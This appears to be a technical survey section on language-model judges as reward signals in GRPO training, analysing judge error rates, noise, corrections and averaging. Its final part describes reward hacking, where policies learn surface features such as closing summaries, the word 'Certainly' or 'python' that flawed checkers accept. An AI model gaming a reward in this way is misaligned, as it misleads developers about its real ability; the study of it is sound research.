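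Changing a judge's prompt can affect its verdicts as much as running it again. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. Pandit and colleagues had judges find the first wrong step in a solution, either by asking for it directly or by asking for a verdict on every step. They scored the judges by balanced F1, which is high only if a judge does well on both flawed and sound solutions. Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore work poorly with another.

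### Errors planted in sound traces

Testing whether a judge detects defects requires traces with known defects. Mittal and Arike (2026) made such traces for their benchmark, *C²-Faith*, by damaging good solutions. They describe the benchmark as a test of "faithfulness", but its two parts, causality and coverage, are closer to validity and coherence.

Mittal and Arike began with 450 solutions from PRM800K, each with at least five steps and a median of 13. Human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. For the causality tests, a language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed. In one example, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24", which is true but is not the statement the solution needs.

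Mittal and Arike then gave three judges two tests. In the first, the judges received the altered step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, they received the whole trace and had to identify the first step that did not follow, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the original solutions to count false positives.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
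|---|---|---|---|
| **Single steps** | | | |
| Altered steps detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| J | 0.713 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| **Whole traces** | | | |
| Altered traces flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Sound traces flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| J | 0.344 | 0.391 | 0.538 |
| Altered step named exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

J is the detection rate (1 minus the false acceptance rate) minus the rate of wrongful flags. For o4-mini, J is 0.920 − 0.104 = 0.816 on single steps and 0.942 − 0.404 = 0.538 on whole traces. On the single-step test, DeepSeek-V3.1 detects the most altered steps but has the lowest J, because it also flags nearly a third of the sound ones.

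*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for evaluating judges because it does not depend on how common errors are in the text being judged. J also determines how much of a reward signal remains when the judge makes random errors. J does not give the probability that a flag is right, because that depends heavily on how common errors are in the text. With o4-mini's single-step rates, 90% of flags are right if half of all steps are wrong, but only 32% if one step in 20 is wrong.

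All three judges flagged at least 40% of the sound traces, which would make them poor filters. The prompts may be part of the reason. As printed, the prompts for both tests include the steps but not the question, and the single-step prompt requires all the information behind a step to appear in earlier steps. A sound step that takes a number from the question could therefore look unsupported. This is most likely near the start of a trace, which could help explain why the judges tended to name a step that was too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps on average. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges do this because they stop at the first step that looks suspicious. Rerunning the test with the question included would help to separate the two explanations.

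Planted errors also differ from natural ones because only one step changes, and the later steps still follow from the original version. Applied to the pens problem, this method might produce "96 − 15 = 72 good pens" followed by "81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags". In trace D, the false 72 carries through to the answer, so a judge reading the whole trace has no such mismatch to help it find the error. The altered steps that o4-mini caught had a much higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed, and Mittal and Arike conclude that errors expressed in words are harder to check. Their results cover only competition mathematics and one prompt per test.

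### From step verdicts to a trace score

When every step must pass, wrongful flags build up with the length of the trace, as the first section showed. If o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of sound steps independently, a flawless trace of 13 steps would pass with a probability of

0.896¹³ ≈ 0.24

At DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of 29.6%, the figure is about 1%.

Averaging the verdicts avoids this severity but makes a single bad step less visible. With pass-or-fail verdicts, taking the minimum is the same as requiring every step to pass. We can compare averaging with taking the minimum by applying o4-mini's single-step rates to two 13-step traces, one flawless and one with a single bad step.

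| Trace score | Sound trace scores higher | Tie | Flawed trace scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the verdicts | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Minimum of the verdicts | 23% | 75% | 2% |

The minimum step score rarely ranks the flawed trace above the sound one, but it ties them three times out of four, usually because both have failed. The mean produces fewer ties but more wrong rankings. When the minimum is used to pass or fail whole traces, its J is only 0.22, compared with 0.82 for the individual step verdicts. Graded step scores would break most of the ties, but a trace's score would then depend entirely on its lowest-scoring step.

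In practice, a judge's errors are not independent, and a judge that reads the whole trace can weigh one step against another. In the whole-trace test, o4-mini passed 59.6% of the sound traces, the rate expected if it had wrongly flagged about 4% of steps independently, rather than 10.4%. *Reasoning Jury* applied a panel of judges to much longer traces, about 154 steps on average, and the panel flagged 33% of those with correct answers. If the panel had wrongly flagged 1% of steps independently, it would have flagged 79% of those traces.

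The minimum has a second weakness on long traces, which is that it penalises a harmless error as heavily as one that makes the final answer wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that erroneous steps seldom affected the final answer. Of the errors that did not affect it, the model abandoned 40% by trying another strategy, corrected 33% after checking them, and dropped 10% when it rejected the assumption behind them.

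### Missing steps

The tests so far mostly cover wrong steps. A missing premise, as in trace C, is more central to coherence, and judges are much worse at noticing it.

For the coverage part of *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. The judges were given the question this time and rated how complete the trace's reasoning was, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores from the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

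| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

In a 13-step trace, the largest deletion removes six of the eight middle steps, which still leaves seven of the original 13. A score of 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present, so it is generous here but not absurd. The references may also be wrong, since GPT-4.1, one of the judges under test, produced them and no person checked them. This does not seem to have favored GPT-4.1, because o4-mini's average was closer to the reference at every level.

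The small drop in the judges' scores is a problem however reliable the references are. As the number of missing steps rises from one to six, o4-mini's average score falls by 0.84 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 0.61. Responses in a training group may differ by only one missing step, and noise would easily hide the resulting difference in score.

Madiraju's experiment from October 2026 is a harsher version of the same test. Judges with up to 26 billion parameters passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions that lacked a required step, and flagged at most 3.3% of intact solutions. J was 0.19 for the smallest model and below 0.1 for the other three. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented fact but 4.7% of those with a deleted step. Madiraju points out that the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was there. Passing trace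 C is reasonable under that instruction. Larger judges explicitly told to look for gaps might do much better.

A judge can supply a missing step without being asked to, as an example in *LogicGraph* (2026) shows. In the example, a system is operational and has dispensers, and under a numbered rule any such system is controlled. One solution cites the rule to conclude that the system is controlled, while another draws the same conclusion from the two facts alone. A formal verifier rejects the second solution, but the language-model judges accept it. The rule's number suggests that it was given in the question. If so, a lenient human reader might accept the step too.

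Better instructions may not be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied judges that check medical notes for omitted facts. Rewording the prompt, changing the scope of the criteria and taking votes did not make detection usable, but listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one did. A coherence judge could similarly list every quantity and claim that a step uses, then search the question and earlier steps for each. In trace C, the search for 81 would fail. This method doesn't require a list of ideal steps, because the step itself contains the items to look up. It is an extrapolation from medical notes, though, and would still need a rule for premises too obvious to state.

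### Natural errors and newer judges

Judges that do well on planted errors can do badly on real ones. GPT-4.1's J falls from 0.71 on the single steps of *C²-Faith* to 0.12 on *Hard2Verify*, and o4-mini's falls from 0.82 to 0.50. *Hard2Verify* also has harder problems and solutions from stronger models, so the change from planted to real errors isn't the only cause of the drop. The table adds four 2026 models that *Reasoning Jury* tested on the same solutions with a different prompt. The rates are calculated from each study's published summary figures.

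| Judge | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 0.12 |
| o4-mini | 52% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 10% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 11% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 10% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 15% | 0.68 |

GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 11% of sound steps in *C²-Faith* but 2% here, where it accepted nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges also accept almost every step once the mathematics becomes too hard for them. A judge's error rates therefore depend on the prompt and the kind of problem, and a developer can't assume they will hold for new training questions without testing.

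The 2026 judges are not always better than older ones. With Pandit and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8, and *Reasoning Jury* reports 85.3 for the newer GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. More time to reason does help. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

Step errors harm the trace verdict less here than in the 13-step example. When Pandit and colleagues passed a solution only if every step passed, o4-mini's J rose from 0.50 on steps to 0.68 on whole solutions. The flawed solutions contain at least 3.9 wrong steps on average, so the judge has several chances to catch one, and o4-mini rarely flagged a sound step. Requiring every step to pass is therefore most harmful when wrong steps are rare and the judge often flags sound ones.

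Judges are also weak at catching gaps in reasoning when the errors occur naturally. In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and dealt with only one of them. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, but the human annotators rejected it as incomplete. These solutions are also finished, which makes them tidier than the traces a model writes while it is thinking. *Reasoning Jury* measured a balanced F1 of 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 on DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning traces with human labels, compared with 73.7 on *Hard2Verify*.

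### Length and style

Some judge errors depend on features of the text unrelated to its logic. Most measurements of these errors come from general responses rather than reasoning traces. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred responses with headings, lists and other formatting to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The order of the responses had almost no effect, but Yagubyan found that one judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first response on 21 of 29 tasks.

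The evidence on whether model judges prefer longer responses is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this preference among their known biases. But in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), the correlation between length and score was at most 0.15, and GPT-5 gained nothing from writing answers two to four times as long as those of the models trained for the task. The judge may still have responded to other features of style, since on a five-point scale it rated GPT-4o's answers 0.21 points higher than people did and a Claude Sonnet model's 0.23 points lower.

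Judges are less affected by length, order and irrelevant detail when they reason before giving a verdict, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which tested judges on 1,000 examples with and without a reasoning phase. Of the biases listed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the most worrying for coherence is fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and attends only to the final result. Such a judge would give a Miracle Step full marks whenever the answer looked right, so its coherence score would add little to a check of the answer.

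## How random judge errors reach the training signal

A judge's errors are random if it is equally likely to misjudge any two equally coherent traces, whatever their length or style. Over many samples, random errors weaken the training signal and add noise to it, but they don't favour a particular way of writing, as errors that depend on length or style do. Changes in a verdict between runs of the same judge are random in this sense, but mistakes that the judge repeats on every run may not be.

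### Pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose a judge gives each trace a reward of 1 or 0. Let t be 1 for a coherent trace and 0 for an incoherent one, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A coherent trace earns 1 − b on average and an incoherent one earns a. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)t = a + Jt

If a share m of the traces in a group is coherent, the group's expected mean is a + Jm. GRPO subtracts the mean, and the constant a disappears:

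expected reward − mean = J(t − m)

With a perfect judge, the signal would be t − m. Random errors therefore shrink the signal to a fraction J of its full size, but they do not change its direction as long as J is positive. When J is zero there is no signal, and when J is negative the judge rewards incoherence.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation in a large group depends only on the pass rate, q = a + Jm. The average difference in advantage between a coherent and an incoherent trace is then

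gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

which is also the formula that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive for noisy rewards in general. Take o4-mini's rates on the whole traces of *C²-Faith*: a = 0.058, b = 0.404 and J = 0.538. If half the traces in a group are coherent, it passes 32.7% of them, and the gap is 0.538/0.469, or about 1.15. A perfect judge would produce a gap of 2.

| Coherent traces in the group | Gap, perfect judge | Gap, o4-mini's error rates | Signal remaining |
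|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.71 | 51% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.15 | 57% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.08 | 32% |

The last column falls sharply at 90% because most of o4-mini's errors are false rejections, which occur only on coherent traces. The judge therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, even though its error rates stay the same. A judge whose errors were mostly false acceptances would instead be least useful at the start of training.

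El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply the average GRPO update by exactly this remaining fraction. In Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits the division, the multiplier is J. Besides shrinking the average update, random errors increase the number of responses needed to average out the noise. As a rough rule, that number grows with the inverse square of the remaining fraction, so it is about three times as large at 57% and nearly ten times as large at 32%.

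When the traces in a group don't differ in coherence, any training signal from the judge's verdicts is noise. If all four traces are coherent, a perfect judge passes them all and the advantages are zero. If a judge had o4-mini's false rejection rate and made its errors independently, it would pass some traces and reject others in 85% of such groups, and the policy would learn to imitate some coherent traces and avoid others.

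### Graded scores

Many coherence judges return a number instead of a verdict. Write the score of response i as

s_i = t_i + n_i

where t_i is its true coherence and n_i is noise that averages zero and has no connection with t_i. Let V_t and V_n be the variances of the true coherence and the noise within a group, since anything that all its responses share cancels. The share of the score variance that is real is

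R = V_t / (V_t + V_n)

The covariance of score and truth is V_t, because the noise is unrelated to the truth. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

V_t / (√V_t × √(V_t + V_n)) = √R

In a large group, a response's expected advantage is √R times what a perfect judge would give it. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this factor is the correlation between verdict and truth, shown as percentages in the table above.

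The spaceflight solutions in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* have an R of 0.75, which gives a correlation of 0.87. If the responses were half as spread out in quality, R would be 0.43 and the correlation 0.65. Halving the spread again would reduce R to 0.16 and the correlation to 0.40.

The advantages don't reveal this loss, because after the division a group in which 90% of the variance is real looks as informative as one in which 10% is real. Successful training on coherence also worsens the signal, because V_t shrinks as the policy's traces become more uniformly coherent, while V_n does not. Bounded scoring scales complicate this slightly, since a judge that scores from 1 to 5 can only err downwards on a perfect trace.

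### Tied groups in a composite reward

As the first section showed, when every answer in a group is right, small differences in coherence score produce large advantages under a composite reward. Those differences may be only noise. Suppose four correct responses are equally coherent, but the judge's noise produces scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The standard deviation is 0.035, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Noise alone has produced advantages larger in magnitude than those that right and wrong answers receive in an evenly divided group.

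Now suppose that the two responses scoring 0.60 are wrong and that a correct answer earns 2 points, as in *TRACE*. The rewards are 2.55 and 2.65 for the right answers and 0.60 for each wrong one. Their standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so the advantages are +0.95, +1.05, −1.00 and −1.00. Without noise, they would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The same errors therefore shift an advantage by only about 0.05, 28 times less than in the tied group.

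Ties on accuracy become more common as a policy improves. If it answers a question correctly half the time, independently on each attempt, four responses are all right or all wrong 12.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, four responses tie 66% of the time and 16 responses tie 19% of the time. Late in training, coherence may determine much of what the policy learns, even if the developer gave it a small weight. When the tied responses are all wrong, the policy learns to write the wrong answers that the judge prefers.

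These results come from the formulas, not from training runs. A developer could test them by replacing the coherence component with random numbers of the same spread and training with and without the division. If the derivation is right, the random component should do more damage with the division than without it, and most of the damage should come from questions the policy already answers well.

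### Ways to limit the amplification

Reducing the coherence weight λ helps in mixed groups but not in tied ones, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps small score differences small. A developer could instead normalise accuracy and coherence separately and then add them, so that λ no longer cancels. They could also increase the tiny constant that implementations already add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

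The table applies each method to the two groups above. The separate methods give accuracy a weight of 1 and coherence a weight of 0.5, and the fixed scale assumes that coherence scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.15 within a group.

| Method | All right: 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | Right: 0.55, 0.65; wrong: 0.60, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary division | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 |
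| No division | −0.05, 0, 0, +0.05 | +0.95, +1.05, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Constant of 0.1 added | −0.37, 0, 0, +0.37 | +0.86, +0.95, −0.91, −0.91 |
| Components normalised separately | −0.71, 0, 0, +0.71 | +0.29, +1.71, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Separately, with a fixed scale for coherence | −0.17, 0, 0, +0.17 | +0.83, +1.17, −1.00, −1.00 |

Normalising separately halves the noise in the tied group but greatly increases it in the mixed one, where one right answer gets an advantage of +0.29 and the other +1.71. With a coherence weight above 0.71, noise alone would give a right answer a negative advantage. The fixed scale avoids this because it does not stretch a narrow set of scores to the usual range.

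Every method that shrinks noise also shrinks real differences of the same size. If the trace that scored 0.65 really was better than the one that scored 0.55, the policy would hardly learn from that difference without the division. The choice depends on R within tied groups, which a developer can partly check by scoring the same responses twice. If the two sets of scores rank the responses differently, most of the spread is noise. If they agree, the judge is at least consistent, though it could be making the same mistake both times.

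### Training with flipped rewards

Researchers have tested the pass-or-fail theory with checkers of final answers and programs, but not with coherence judges. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using GRPO with groups of eight responses. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped them at chosen rates, independently for each response. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

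| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning. The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse was much faster than a J of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues think this is partly because a deteriorating policy may write longer responses, and the software adds false rejections by giving no reward to any response over the length limit.

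The two settings with J = 0.3 had different results, so J alone does not determine the outcome. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are more harmful, and say that this agrees with their analysis of late training. But by that analysis, the judge that makes no false rejections should do better, and it did worse here. The gap formula explains the difference better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with false rejections only and 0.68 with false acceptances only, because a judge that accepts most wrong programs raises the standard deviation without adding information. If 90% of responses were right, the order would reverse, with gaps of 0.68 and 1.76 respectively. False rejections should therefore do more harm when a policy's traces are already mostly coherent.

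Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning but does not change where it ends, as long as J is positive. They estimate that training with a judge with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Their equations imply a greater slowdown near the end. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes about 3.2 times as many steps. With a judge that makes some false rejections, the share falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps itself, so the same reduction takes ten times as many. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still below the clean one, so it could not show whether they would have caught up.

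Errors in real checkers are less evenly spread than random flips. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with weak unit tests that accept some faulty programs but still distinguish right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts for a positive J, false acceptances did not grow in any of three model families, though they declined in only one and stayed level in the other two rather than dying out. Close to half of the reward from these false acceptances still went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks with poor tests. The policy can therefore learn the wrong thing on particular questions even when the errors look harmless on average.

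A policy can still get worse when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An accuracy of 81% corresponds to a J of about 0.6 if right and wrong responses are equally common and the judge is equally accurate on both. The errors of those judges were probably not random, and if so, the derivation does not apply to them.

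Random rewards can raise accuracy, even though a reward that ignores the response has J = 0 and should teach the model nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen gains vanished on newer exam questions. Researchers still disagree about whether the cause is the training algorithm's clipping rule, prior exposure to the test questions or the model's existing ability. Higher accuracy after adding a coherence reward therefore does not show that the coherence score contained information, and a training run with random scores is needed for comparison.

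### Why the reported losses differ

Studies with similar amounts of noise report very different losses. Lv and colleagues, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), inverted the rewards for whole questions, while El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses. The figures for Lv and colleagues' study come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Study | Policy and test | J | Accuracy, noisy rewards | Accuracy, clean rewards |
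|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python problems | 0.3 | 14.6–16.0% | 20.8% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 62.2% | 74.3% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 24.9% | 52.2% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 on average | 72.0% | 75.9% |

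The differences depend partly on whether the errors affect individual responses or whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two. Flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run's, while flipping only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

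Tied groups may explain why flipping individual rewards does more harm than flipping whole groups. If all eight responses to a question are right, flipping the whole group leaves them tied, and the policy learns nothing from it. Flipping one response's reward breaks the tie. In GRPO, that response then gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. With 10% of individual rewards flipped, 57% of such groups would contain at least one flip. A coherence judge that scores each response separately makes this more harmful kind of error.

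The training budget also matters, because a policy that learns more slowly is less accurate when training stops. The KL penalty, a common part of the training objective, matters too. It grows as the policy moves away from the original model, and the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward signal. A weaker reward signal therefore makes the policy settle at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always lower this final accuracy.

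Random judge errors have less effect when the penalty is weaker. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts at 50% with a penalty weight of 2 settles at about 76% with a perfect judge and 63% with o4-mini's error rates. With a weight of 0.1, both settle above 99.9%. The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy, but real training takes small steps. A limited training budget may therefore explain more of the reported losses than a weak penalty does.

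The studies also differ in their use of ratio clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of a response. El Mansouri and colleagues trained without it, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Models also differ in how well they tolerate noise, and nobody has explained why. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model tolerated inverted rewards on 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J averages 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly higher at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7 (52.6% against 51.0%), probably by chance.

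### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, a backward correction can undo the average effect of the errors. It replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / J

whose expected value is exactly t. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. A truly right response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The correction makes the rewards unbiased but not less noisy. When J is 0.1, a single flipped verdict changes the corrected reward by 10 points.

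*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also introduces a forward correction, which needs only the false rejection rate, b. It multiplies the update by b after a pass and by b − 1 after a fail, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A right response passes 80% of the time, so its average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the correction directly lowers the probability of wrong responses only, and right responses become more likely because probabilities must add up to 1. To estimate b during training, the researchers had a second model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

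Ordinary GRPO normalisation cancels both corrections. Each correction only adds a constant to the rewards or multiplies them by a constant, and subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes both kinds of change. The researchers therefore skip this normalisation and use a fixed or slowly changing scale.

With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. The gain was larger in a test where the false rejection rate was 5% for some response formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on the noisy rewards, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Part of that gain could come from the change in normalisation, which the uncorrected run did not use.

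In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group mean from the backward-corrected rewards leaves the ordinary advantages divided by J. If the developer uses one pair of error rates for every question, as El Mansouri and colleagues did, the correction only increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty. At J = 0.7, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's GSM8K accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training with clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the clean run's reward weight was too low, which they could test by multiplying that weight by 1/0.7.

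For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise and divide by that. With two real reward models as judges, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% for one judge and from 72.4% to 75.2% for the other. They also tried the backward correction with ordinary normalisation, which by their argument should change nothing. With the first judge, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. If the two runs were equivalent, chance can produce a difference of 3.7 points, which is larger than either reported gain.

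The error rates are also hard to estimate. El Mansouri and colleagues measured their judges on 747 correct solutions and 747 copies with altered numbers. AceMath-7B-RM had a J of 0.59 and the other judge had 0.46, yet without correction both policies learned less from AceMath. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with AceMath and 64.0% with the other judge. Altered numbers may be easier to detect than a policy's natural mistakes, so the measured J could be too high. GPT-4.1's J was far lower on natural errors than on planted ones, so a correction based on the planted ones would have been much too weak.

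A coherence judge is even harder to calibrate. A second model can recheck an arithmetic answer against a key, but finding a coherence judge's false rejections requires careful human labels, and people disagree about what a trace may leave out. The judge's error rates also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi also report that the forward correction failed, even when it used the true error rates, if the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes. Neither correction has been tested against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

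### Averaging scores and judges

If a developer scores a trace k times and the errors are independent, averaging the scores reduces the noise variance from V_n to V_n/k. For the closely matched responses above, with R = 0.43, averaging five scores raises R to 0.79 and the correlation with true coherence from 0.65 to 0.89.

When a judge gives several pass-or-fail verdicts on a trace, the share of passes is a better score than the majority vote. If the judge has o4-mini's error rates, half the traces are coherent, and each trace gets three independent verdicts, a majority vote raises the correlation with the truth from 0.57 for a single verdict to 0.67, while the share of passes raises it to 0.77. The majority vote does worse because it scores a trace that passes twice the same as one that passes three times.

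Rerunning one judge removes only the errors that vary between runs. For example, gpt-oss-120b missed about 26% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* on all three of its runs. Different judges have different weaknesses, but they also share some. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the noise variance of the average of k judges is

V_n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the shared part, ρV_n. Averaging k judges works as well as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

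According to Gupta and Joshi, Kohli found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine leading models together gave about as much information as two independent ones. If the formula above applies to that result, ρ is about 0.44, and no number of similar judges could give more information than 2.3 independent ones. The table applies this value of ρ to the closely matched responses, assuming that each judge is as noisy as the original.

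| Judging method | Share of variance that is real | Correlation with true coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Nine judges worth two independent ones | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Using nine judges costs nine times as much as using one, but gives less than half the improvement that nine independent judges would. In Kohli's tests, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models the judges' shared biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but neither this method nor the ones Kohli tried have been tested in reinforcement learning.

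Kohli's figure may not carry over to training on coherence. If all nine judges are too harsh on a question, their errors are correlated, but subtracting the group mean removes them. Correlated error still affects training if the judges make the same mistakes about which of several responses to a question is better. A developer can measure this by having people rank a sample of responses to the same question and checking how often the judges share a ranking mistake.

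## Systematic judge errors that training can exploit

A judge makes a systematic error when its mistakes depend on a property of the text, such as its tone or layout. If it wrongly accepts traces with that property, those traces receive too much reward, and training makes the property more common. The judge's error rate then rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

Suppose a judge is always right, except that it passes any incoherent trace that ends with a tidy summary. If 5% of the policy's incoherent traces end this way, the false acceptance rate is 5% and J is 0.95. If training raises that share to 80%, the false acceptance rate is 80% and J is 0.20.

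If a judge passes only the one trace with a summary in a GRPO group of eight incoherent traces, that trace gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. A random error would produce the same advantages, but random errors would not consistently favor traces with a particular feature. When 5% of traces have summaries, about a third of such groups contain at least one, and training on those groups consistently reinforces summaries. Once nearly every trace has a summary, the judge passes nearly everything, the advantages shrink to zero and the policy stops learning about coherence.

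Systematic false rejections are usually less dangerous than false acceptances, because the policy can get more reward by avoiding whatever the judge wrongly rejects. This does little harm if the judge penalizes a way of writing fractions, but it could do more if the judge penalizes something useful. *TRACE* marks down rebuttals, for example, so a policy trained on it might stop considering alternatives.

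### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors in a checker of final answers, not a coherence judge. The questions were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which software can check exactly, so the researchers could add one flaw at a time to a perfect checker and still track the policy's true accuracy. They trained two base models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses per question, and then tested them on 500 new sums.

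| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
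| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

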